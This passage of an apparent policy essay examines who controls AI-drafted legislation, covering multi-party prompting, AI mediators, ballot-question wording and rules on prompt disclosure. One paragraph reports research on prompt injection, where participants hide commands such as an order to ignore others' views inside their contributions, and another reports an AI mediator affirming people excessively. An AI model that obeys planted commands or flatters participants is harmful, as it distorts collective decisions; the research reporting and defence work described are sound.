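An official who insists on 8 risks ending up with 2.10. If both sides know what the median member wants, each does best to propose 5, so the right to vote for the second draft saves another 3 euros. The rival draft doesn't have to win to have this effect. In practice the two sides would have to guess what the median member wants, so their drafts would probably end up on either side of 5. For a full ordinance that sets hours and exemptions as well as a price, there may be no such safe position.

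If members can amend freely, the second draft matters mostly for clauses that nobody would otherwise have thought to change.

### What the second draft costs

Opposing prompts take the model little time to run, but reviewers need much longer to check the results. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants spent about 11 minutes on each factual claim. If the two ordinances raised 20 disputed points that each took as long to check, each councillor would need nearly four hours. Lawyers would also have two texts to check. The procedure therefore makes sense for a new charge on every driver, but hardly for a change to the office's opening hours.

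The opposition should also choose the second prompter, because a mayor who made the choice might pick a friend who objects to very little. But a second prompter who prefers the existing charge to anything likely to pass gains from delay, so the council would need a deadline after which it considers the first draft alone.

### When both prompts share an assumption

If both prompts ask for a charge, the drafts will differ on the amount, but neither will mention bus lanes or higher parking fees. If the clerk's traffic data overstate the number of cars, both drafts will repeat the error. And if both parties want councillors' own cars to be exempt, neither will annotate that clause, so the second party adds nothing there, like a second expert with the same bias as the first.

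When both sides use the same model, their drafts also share its defaults. If neither prompt mentions camera records, both ordinances may keep them for the same length of time, and the agreement will look like a consensus. Using models from different companies would help only a little, since the models that Röttger and colleagues and Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar leanings.

The clerk could list the clauses on which the two drafts agree and send those to an independent lawyer. The parties have already gone over the disagreements, which usually get the most attention. The list would still not reveal an option that both drafts leave out.

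### When one side writes better prompts

If one side writes much better prompts, the council will again be comparing a strong frame with a weak one. Some of this skill is already public knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, on British policy questions. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found that to be the most persuasive strategy. A party with a professional prompt writer will know this, but a councillor working alone may not. A councillor who writes the notes by hand could be at an even greater disadvantage.

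The council could give both sides the same trained assistant, much as legislatures give every member access to the same lawyers. That would narrow the gap in skill, but the model might still argue one side better. To check for this, the clerk could have the model write for and against several earlier ordinances, using equally detailed prompts, and ask readers which case was stronger. If the model usually made the stronger case for higher charges, the councillor who wants 1 euro should be free to use another model or a human drafter.

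Even two well-matched prompters represent only their own interests. Their prompts may leave out people neither side had a reason to mention, such as a disabled driver who needs an exemption or a night-shift nurse who cares more about the hours than the price.

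## Does it help to let every party prompt?

A city could also ask the nurse and the disabled driver to prompt. In multi-party prompting, a model writes one draft from several parties' instructions, so no single person's wording decides what goes in. Most systems researchers have built for this produce short statements or budgets, not whole ordinances, but we can still use them to see who controls the result.

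### From many opinions to one text

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, looks for a statement that a small group can agree on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
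2. A language model writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines these predictions to pick the best ones.
4. The group members rank those statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the predicted election did most to make the statements popular.

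The voting rule in that election can change the result. Suppose five residents want congestion charges of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 euros. Minimising their total distance from the outcome gives a charge of 3 euros. Minimising the distance for the least satisfied person gives 5.50, which rises to 8.50 if the fifth resident claims to want 15. Tessler and colleagues warn that systems which weigh how strongly people feel may reward exaggeration, and the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead.

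A group that can't agree on one statement could publish several. Generative social choice is a method for choosing a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 residents and five statements, the procedure in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) looks for a statement and a group of 20 residents, chosen so that the least satisfied of the 20 likes the statement as much as possible. It adds that statement to the set, removes those 20 people and repeats the search among the other 80. A council that received five ordinances chosen this way would see options that a single prompter might have withheld. But ten disabled drivers with a shared concern would be guaranteed a statement only if the organiser allowed ten statements instead of five.

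*A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) studies a shared document in which anyone may propose a paragraph, or vote on one, at any time. Finanser and Talmon prove that voters are most satisfied under a rule that gives each person one vote, divided equally among the paragraphs they vote on. A nurse who votes only on the charging hours would outweigh nine opponents who each vote on ten paragraphs. The rule protects people with one strong concern, but a motorists' association could exploit it by telling its members to vote only on the charge.

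Under this rule the text may never settle, because voters can always change their votes. Finanser and Talmon prove that no rule can both maximise satisfaction and guarantee an eventually stable text. They propose rules that become more demanding over time, which did well in simulations. A city would still need someone to decide when the ordinance was finished, and that person could close the document just after an edit they liked. As in the bargaining models, controlling the last proposal is an advantage. The model also treats paragraphs as independent, so one paragraph setting the charge at 5 euros and another setting it at 6 could both pass.

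### An agent for each person

These methods require people to read, write and vote, often more than once. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to save them most of that effort. Each person gets an AI agent, a language model that interviews them briefly and then speaks for them in a discussion with four other agents. Each agent sends one message per round. After every round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts or revises the policy.

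The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and letting people own and be paid for their data. If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, a tenth of the money goes to a different priority than the person wanted, so the two budgets match by 90%.

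In the main experiment, language models also played the people. The researchers ran 5,947 deliberations and randomly varied each person's instructions to their agent. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferred percentages. Agents that spoke later in the round also had more influence. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

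An agent's influence also varied with its underlying model. Agents on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

Anthis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which every agent ran on a Gemini model. The same instructions mattered:

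| Change | Effect on the match with the person's own budget (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the person's percentages | +2.45 |
| Exaggerating the person's percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects look small, but having an agent in the discussion at all improved the match between a person's budget and a group's result by only 6.2 points. On average, a person's budget matched their own group's result by 75.0% and the results of groups they had no part in by 68.8%.

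If the effects add up, someone whose agent writes 5 words at a time, cooperates fully and gives no figures would gain only about 1.5 points from being represented. Someone whose agent writes 100 words at a time, refuses to compromise and gives figures would gain about 10 points. Few people would give such extreme instructions, but a polite person who says little could plausibly lose much of the benefit of taking part.

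Exaggeration, at least, did not pay. It worked less well than honest figures in the main experiment and no better in the repeat.

### What people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues also recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes in random order. In one, an agent represented them. In another, they joined the discussion themselves alongside four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

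| Process | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion | 7.6 |
| Being represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| A single AI | 6.1 |

The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and joining the discussion. That figure matches a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but the agents closed only about half the gap on the ratings in the table. People rated the procedure about equally fair whether they were represented or took part themselves.

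People also changed their minds slightly more when they took part themselves. Their own preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 points after they joined a discussion and by 13.9 after an agent joined for them. This matters for legislation because a councillor who only receives the result won't have heard the objections that produced it.

The study measured how participants felt about the processes, and no real money or law depended on the outcome. Participants also never discussed anything with other humans. When the researchers asked whether they would prefer human discussion to having an agent, participants split evenly.

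People with less cooperative agents had a stronger preference than the average participant for being represented rather than joining in themselves. One person with a milder agent felt it had been "steamrolled". If people like pushy agents and pushy agents get results, most users will eventually ask for one. Much of the advantage would then presumably cancel out, and nobody's agent would compromise.

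### Policies that please everyone

Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because an earlier task had produced too little disagreement. In that task's 1,000 deliberations, agents wrote three to ten rules for governing "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could let each discussion run for 20 rounds, but it ended every one after the fifth, the earliest allowed, because the agents already agreed.

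The simulated people were very satisfied with their own group's policy. They rated it 4.65 out of 5 for how well it represented them, and 90% of the time they found the rule they most wanted in it. But they were also fairly satisfied with policies they had no part in, rating another group's policy 3.97 on average and finding the rule they most wanted in it 69% of the time. Many of the policies were alike, and 916 of the 1,000 required humans to approve some class of action in advance.

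A list of rules can include everyone's favourite, whereas in a budget more money for one priority means less for another. A rule can also leave the hard part undecided, such as which actions need approval.

Some of the agreement probably came from using language models to play the people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of AI agents the starting answers of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full agreement more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the closest comparisons, and their agreement didn't indicate whether they were right. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) adds that simulated participants may change their opinions without influencing one another, so a shift towards agreement doesn't prove that anyone's argument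 persuaded the others.

Real people can agree on vague wording too. Residents who want charges ranging from 1 to 9 euros might all endorse "a fair charge that protects people who depend on their cars". The official who turns that sentence into an ordinance could still choose any figure in the range and could now claim public support for it, so a process meant to limit the prompter's power would have increased it.

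The organiser could check for this by asking each participant what charge they think a statement implies before they endorse it. If the answers range from 1 to 9 euros, the group has agreed only on the wording. Participants could also divide a fixed sum, as in the budget task, or apply the statement to a few fictional drivers and say what each should pay.

Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements, although the Habermas Machine's statements for small groups were informative. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two further stages. Participants could inspect the text at every stage. But if every table's statement omits a disagreement, it will not reappear later, so the intermediate statements would also need figures.

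They also argue that common ground can be a list of what the group agrees and disagrees on, rather than a shared position. People then settle the disagreements by voting or negotiation. For an ordinance, such a list is probably more useful than a statement everyone likes, because the council can see from it which clauses need a vote.

### The mediator's instructions

Whether a statement is vague depends partly on the prompt given to the mediator, the model that combines everyone's views. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents write opinions for their users, propose joint statements and rank them. They used opinions from ten of its deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a joint statement. In three of these, a single model read all the opinions and wrote the statement, and only its prompt differed. Two other models then judged the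 results, with these scores:

| Mediator's prompt | How ready the statement was to use, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy) | How often it represented users better than the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8 (GPT), 1.4 (Claude) | – |
| "Be specific" | 3.9, 2.9 | 26%, 87% |
| "Strongest position" | 1.7, 1.1 | 42%, 71% |

Asking the mediator to be specific roughly doubled the readiness score, with the same opinions and model. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent people less well than plain ones, but of their two judges, GPT usually rated the specific statement worse on this and Claude usually rated it better. The effect on representation is therefore unclear, but the organiser can clearly decide how much a joint statement commits anyone to.

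In the budget experiments, Anthis and colleagues told the Policy Writer to make real changes to each draft, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more, unless the group clearly favoured the current version. A model told to change something will probably look for complaints, which may be one reason uncooperative agents did well. The researchers did not vary this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

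Gudiño-Rosero varied the number of mediators instead. He built agents from the records of 138 Swiss lawmakers in six parties. Each party's agents then worked out joint statements on proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. He measured the share of a party's internal factions that each statement represented well, as judged by the agents. The joint statements usually did better than the party's own press releases. They did better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, but on only 3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party.

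Giving each faction its own mediator improved results for the Greens and the Centre party but worsened them for the other parties tested. Removing the mediator worsened results for all three parties in that test. An organiser choosing between these arrangements would therefore also choose which parties the process represents better.

The agents may also have represented some parties better than others. The agents' ratings of press releases correlated fairly well with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches for the Social Democrats (0.68), but only weakly for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (0.22).

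A statement that represents more factions can also give voters less information. In a press release opposing a proposed climate fund, the Centre party put the cost at up to 9.5 billion francs a year. The agents' statement included more objections but no figures. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that combining minority concerns into a single statement can hide disputes that voters need to see. He suggests instructing the mediator to list the representatives' disagreements, then testing whether the factions still feel represented.

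A mediator can also harden disagreements by flattering each side. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI that prepared people for a negotiation affirmed them about twice as often as human mediators did. People who talked to the AI came to see their issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to see theirs as less important. The researchers then rewrote the AI's prompts to make it challenge people more. An organiser who wanted a negotiation to fail could write prompts that make it challenge people less.

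### What the organiser still controls

Multi-party prompting spreads control over a draft's content, but somebody still has to set up the process:

| Choice | When one official prompts | When every party prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The official | The organiser |
| Who contributes | The official | The organiser |
| How to combine their views | The official | The organiser |
| What the draft contains | The official and the model's defaults | The participants, the mediator and the models' defaults |
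| Which version to submit | The official | The organiser |

The budget experiments show how much the question can settle in advance. The shares for the four priorities had to add up to 100%, so no agent could add a fifth priority or argue for spending less. A city that asks "How much should drivers pay?" also rules out bus lanes before anyone speaks, so participants need to know who chose the question.

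The choice of participants matters as much here as it does with simulated stakeholders. Real participants can complain that someone is missing, but an agent is less likely to, because its job is to represent one person.

AI agents also make it easy to repeat the process. An organiser who dislikes what a citizens' assembly recommends can't easily convene another one, but could run a discussion between agents 20 times overnight and submit the result they like best. If the council must then accept or reject that text without amending it, the organiser still sets the agenda, though the process looks more legitimate. Publishing every run would remove this advantage, and so would letting council members amend the text.

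### Unequal skill at prompting

Giving everyone an agent does not give everyone equal influence. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which studied a large collection of real chatbot conversations, found that skilled users tend to think through a task with the AI instead of handing it over entirely. An AI representative, by contrast, encourages people to hand over the whole task.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through Low and colleagues' own system had ever revised one, even though the site emailed users each week with something to review. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were also more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default opinions were replacing the information it had about its users. A resident who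 never checks their agent may therefore be adding another copy of the model's default opinion to the count.

Tessler and colleagues note that an AI mediator may also predict preferences less accurately for people who normally write in a language other than English or in non-standard English. Those people's opinions would then count for less, even under a fair voting rule.

Some participants may try to take over the mediator through prompt injection, which means hiding a command in their contribution, such as an order to ignore everyone else's views. Gudiño-Rosero planted such commands among opinions from the British experiment with the Habermas Machine. The models he tested were widely vulnerable, especially when the group was almost evenly divided, which is when one person's contribution matters most. Filtering the contributions and training the model to resist such commands greatly reduced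 the problem. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which studied a large contest between AI negotiators, treats injection as a tactic negotiators will have to plan for.

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, suggest remedies such as showing people what it predicts they want, so that they can correct the predictions, and offering an AI coach to help them express their views. They warn that a coach that builds rapport could also manipulate people. The coach would also need a system prompt, which would give the organiser another way to influence the result.

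Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns and sending large groups through small committees, but have tested neither. They present agents as a way to amplify public participation, not replace it. In their study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

Some of the inequality would be easy to remove. In the budget experiments, the researchers told the interviewing agents not to ask for percentages, so people who volunteered them gained an advantage. The agents could have removed that advantage by asking everyone one extra question. An organiser could also cap message length and rotate the speaking order.

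Stubbornness is harder to equalise, because some people have good reason for it. Anthis and colleagues point out that people with more detailed and assertive views may deserve an agent that argues harder. A nurse who has to drive to night shifts should probably hold out longer than a resident who rarely drives. But a lobbyist can also tell an agent to hold out, and the mediator can observe only that both agents refuse to compromise.

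## What rules could limit the prompter's control?

Even when every party writes its own prompts, whoever organises the process chooses the question. Governments that call referendums have the same advantage, because they usually write the ballot question. Britain limits it by having an independent body check the wording before the vote.

### Testing the question

In 2015, the bill for Britain's referendum on EU membership contained a yes-or-no question, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Electoral Commission (2015), which regulates British referendums, must by law report on whether voters can understand a proposed question. It hired a research firm to run 5 focus groups and 89 interviews, and asked campaigners, academics and plain-language experts for their views.

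People understood the question easily, but some thought it favoured staying, because it mentioned only that option and because "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing the yes/no answers with the two options written out. The Commission can only advise Parliament, but the prime minister accepted the change, as Freeman reported in *EU vote will not be a yes/no choice* (2015). A government that prefers a slanted question can still ignore the Commission, but it has to do so publicly.

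Polls suggest that the wording mattered, although the Commission thought the original question was "not significantly leading". Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two polls, each of which split its sample between different wordings. In ICM's poll, "yes" led by 18 points and "remain" by 10. In ComRes's, "yes" led by 27 and "remain" by 18. Interviews can reveal that people find a question unfair, but 89 interviews are too few to measure a shift of a few points.

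The polls are weak evidence that the new wording decided the 2016 result, even though Leave won by less than 4 points. The samples were small, and the pollsters asked a year before the vote, when few people were paying attention to the EU. It is also unclear what made the old question seem biased. Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* notes that nobody had raised such worries about the yes-or-no question on Scottish independence. The word "remain" may have made the EU question seem biased.

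### How far does wording move votes?

Survey experiments have found very large effects. In 2016, Pennsylvanians voted on a higher retirement age for judges, and the question on the ballot left out the existing age. Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, reports an experiment that compared this question with two alternatives. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll ran a similar test on questions worded by Pennsylvania's Department of State. The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022) describes an experiment by Ted Rossier, who asked 502 people about a tax rise to pay for schools. (One cent per dollar is a 22% increase if the existing tax is about 4.5 cents.)

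| Proposal | Wording | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Later retirement for judges | Final ballot question | 64% |
| Later retirement for judges | Earlier official question | 45% |
| Later retirement for judges | Plain language | 37% |
| Department of State questions | Official wording | 31% |
| Department of State questions | Plain language | 42% |
| Tax rise for schools | "One cent per dollar" | 60% |
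| Tax rise for schools | "A 22 percent increase" | 33% |

Wording seems to affect real votes less than survey answers. The proposal on judges passed with 51% of the vote, far below the 64% in the survey. Yost thinks weeks of news about a court case over the wording showed voters what the question left out. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues also found smaller effects. Wordings that played on people's attachment to the status quo changed support by 5 to 8 points, and the least informed people shifted most.

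The best evidence comes from Fresno County, California, which mistakenly used the old wording of two state ballot measures in the 2010 election after courts had ordered changes. Voters in the rest of the state saw the new wording. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) found that the wording affected votes on a little-noticed measure about dividing tax revenue between the state and local governments, but had no statistically significant effect on a fiercely contested measure to overturn the state's global-warming law.

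Most proposals are more like the tax measure. The Journalist's Resource describes Arkansas surveys, taken a week or two before elections, in which only about one in four voters could identify any measure on the ballot. An ordinance on scooter parking will get even less attention. So wording matters most for proposals that nobody is likely to spend money testing.

In many American states, politicians write the ballot text, and opponents have to go to court to change it. The results vary a good deal:

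- In California in 2026, the attorney general changed the title of a voter identification measure. The original title said that it "Establishes Additional Voter Identification and Citizenship Verification Requirements". The new one said that it "Prohibits Citizens from Voting Unless They Present Government-Issued Identification". According to the Hoover Institution's *Proposition Lab*, a court ruled that the new title was "sufficient".
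- In Ohio in 2024, a board controlled by Republicans described a measure against gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for political advantage, as one that would require it. The state's supreme court let that description stand, according to the Associated Press' *Ohio Supreme Court clears ballot language*. Court News Ohio's *Ballot Language for Redistricting Amendment Approved With Two Revisions Required* reports that the judges split 4–3 and ordered changes to only two of eight disputed passages.
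- In Arizona in August 2026, the supreme court ruled that Republican lawmakers had acted illegally by giving voters an argumentative explanation of a school voucher measure, as Riley and Fischer reported in *AZ court voids vouchers ballot explanation; signature validity still being weighed* (2026).

A court can only reject wording after somebody sues, usually when the ballot deadline is close. The British system works earlier and doesn't need a plaintiff.

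Prompts are harder to test than ballot questions, which are a sentence or two long, stay fixed for weeks, and are seen by every voter. An official may send a model 30 messages in an afternoon, each depending on the last reply. Nobody could test all of those, but an agency could test the system prompt and any templates that staff use often. It could run two versions of a template 100 times each and compare the clauses in the drafts. An official could still bypass the test by adding one loaded sentence to an approved template.

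Citizens' assemblies face a similar problem with their remit, meaning the question and limits that members receive before they start. France's 2019 climate convention had to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030, so the target was already fixed. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of citizens chooses the subjects for new assemblies. A city could similarly let a standing panel of residents write the first prompt for any major ordinance. But whoever prepares the panel's briefing papers could narrow the question, and officials would still write the later prompts.

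### Keeping the prompts

Even if nobody can check a prompt before the model answers, reviewers could read it afterwards. Freedom-of-information laws already cover some prompts, including Peter Kyle's, which New Scientist obtained in 2025. The same year, cities in Washington State, including Everett and Bellingham, released their staff's chatbot logs in response to public-records requests.

Such records can reveal assumptions that aren't visible in the final text, like the one behind Kyle's question about slow AI adoption. But these came out only because journalists requested them. A city council that votes within days can't wait for a records request, so it needs the prompts attached to the draft.

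Even an accurate log leaves a lot out. The head of the transport department may tell a junior official in the corridor to "get me to 9 euros", and the official may then type a neutral request and edit the number by hand. Someone who wants a clean record can work out the slanted version on a personal phone, then enter a neutral-looking prompt on the office system that produces the same result. The log may also lack the system prompt, the attached documents or the information the tool has stored about the user.

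Discarded drafts are a particular problem, because a prompt and an answer look the same whether the official asked once or 14 times. A clerk could check for discarded drafts by rerunning the recorded prompt, say 20 times, to see how unusual the submitted draft is. If only one rerun in 20 produces a charge as high as 9 euros, an official would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of getting a charge that high. The official might still have got the submitted draft on the first attempt, so the clerk would have reason to ask questions but no proof. The clerk would also need the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn.

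An official can also hide things in a long log. Someone who attaches 400 pages of conversation has disclosed everything but can be fairly sure that no councillor will read it. A one-page note listing the instructions that changed the policy would be more useful, as long as anyone who doubts the note can read the full log.

### Amendments, time and reasons

Unlike disclosure, rules about the final decision work even if nobody knows how the prompter wrote the draft. Members who can amend a text, or put a rival draft to a vote, can remove what they dislike without proving that anyone slanted it. The person who runs the meeting can weaken these rights by setting an early deadline for amendments or scheduling the rival draft last. Members also have to notice a clause before they can amend it, so the right to amend helps little unless they have time to read the draft.

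Since 2016, California's constitution has required the legislature to publish a bill in its final form for 72 hours before passing it, except in emergencies. This stops legislators from replacing the text at the last minute, but the waiting period is the same for a 3-page bill as for a 300-page one, which takes 25 hours to read at five minutes a page. A waiting period that grew with the length of the text would suit AI-written bills better, though a prompter might respond by splitting one long bill into ten short ones.

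The Administrative Procedure Act also normally requires American federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and issue the final rule with a detailed justification. Courts can strike down a rule that they find "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Outsiders can therefore use comments to bring back an option that the prompter left out. If a commenter points out that a cheaper safety device exists, the agency can't simply ignore the comment.

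In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) describes two arguments that could get an AI-written rule struck down in court. The simpler argument is that language models make mistakes, and courts look for them. The second is that an agency whose staff merely proofread a model's output has not done the thinking that the law requires, even if the rule is sound. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, calls the second argument reasonable but untested. It draws on earlier rulings that responsibility for a policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer". He also urges people who comment on rules to demand that the Department of Transportation disclose its use of AI.

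The former officials who warned in August 2026 that courts might overturn such rules were also worried about the comments. SEJ reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting saves much work, but it can lose the most useful comments. If a city used such a tool on its congestion charge, the tool would probably count a letter saying "build bus lanes instead" as opposition, and officials would see the percentage opposed but not the suggestion.

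These duties are more likely to catch careless prompters than clever ones. A model that can draft a rule can also draft the justification and the replies to comments, for whatever option the official typed in. Judges mostly examine the reasons an agency gives, so a one-sided rule with competent reasons may well survive. Review also comes late, often after companies have spent money complying. The Act doesn't apply to Congress, which can pass a law without giving any reasons.

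### The proposed California amendment

NPR reported that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made in breach of that ban would be invalid. Legislators could still use AI for research and for comparing or summarising laws. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval. Krell chose this route partly because she hopes it will get voters talking about the role of AI.

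Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, the law professor who worries about lawmakers losing their skills, told NPR that a law against using AI needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom". The difficulty is easy to see in a few invented cases:

| How the bill came about | Who chose its terms | Would the amendment void it? |
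|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist prompts a model for the exact terms a client wants, and a legislator introduces the result unread | The lobbyist | Probably not, since a person chose the terms |
| A legislator types one vague line and introduces whatever comes back | Mostly the model | Perhaps |
| A legislator types the same line, and colleagues then debate and amend the bill for a month | The model and the legislature | Unclear |

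The lobbyist has far more control than either legislator, yet the lobbyist's bill looks the safest. The amendment targets the machine's role, so it does little about a person who uses the machine to get their own way. It might even help such a person, because a detailed prompt is good evidence that a human made the decisions. A defender of the second bill could also argue that people made the decision, since a majority of both houses voted for it.

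The penalty would also discourage disclosure. A challenger would need the prompts and drafts to show that AI replaced human judgement. Legislators would be fairly safe if they kept no records, because a full log would give opponents the evidence to void the law. The three lawmakers who volunteered that they had used AI to draft bills would have had good reason to stay quiet. A rule that voided laws only when the sponsor concealed the use of AI would reward openness, though someone would still have to discover the concealment.

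Krell is right that legislators can give up decisions without noticing. Cary Coglianese, who sees benefits in AI drafting, also told NPR that lawmakers who rely on it too much may stop thinking problems through. A much smaller rule could address this by requiring the sponsor to explain each main provision in committee without notes. A sponsor who can't say why the bill exempts half the city's vans would have a harder time passing it, whether the exemption came from a model or a lobbyist.

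### A named owner and a second reader

AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* by Helming and Marsh, are milder. They ask staff to treat a chatbot's answer as a first draft full of choices that somebody else made, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The guidelines apply whenever a chatbot could affect the goal, the interests that count, the options or the reasons given. They would not normally cover copying figures from documents into a table.

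For work that qualifies, the office names an owner, who is responsible for how they use the chatbot, and a checker. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other framings they considered. If the record is missing or too thin, the checker sends the work back. Helming and Marsh want managers to set aside time for this even when staff are under pressure.

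Helming and Marsh's worked example is a ministerial brief on traffic congestion. An official called Alex first lists the main stakeholders without using AI and sends the list to a manager. Alex then asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce congestion, and it recommends congestion pricing. When Alex asks again with low-income commuters in mind, it recommends public transport. Any stakeholder that Alex adds after opening the chatbot gets a label, so the manager can see what changed. The dialogue is invented, and Helming and Marsh don't report a trial of the method, but the first list is an easy precaution that gives the manager something to compare with the draft.

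Helming and Marsh also suggest swap tests. To check for sycophancy, the official repeats a prompt with a different audience or concern and sees whether the recommendation changes. To check for bias against a source, the official gives the model the same argument under another organisation's name. Helming and Marsh also warn colleagues who get similar answers from chatbots not to treat this as independent agreement.

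These checks help an official who wants to avoid being steered by a model, but they are less effective against one who wants to steer everyone else, because the prompter usually owns the record. An official set on 9 euros can run every swap test, write down that the alternatives were less convincing, and submit a record that looks exemplary. The checker may be a manager who also wants 9 euros. The guidelines don't penalise an office that ignores them.

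Still, the guidelines require a named person who can explain how the request was framed, and the California amendment doesn't. In the lobbyist's case, an honest record would show that the legislator had accepted a finished text from outside. An office could make the record harder to manipulate by sending it to the council with the draft and letting an opponent choose one of the swap tests. The official would then have to explain to people who want a different charge why replacing "commuters" with "residents" changed the answer.
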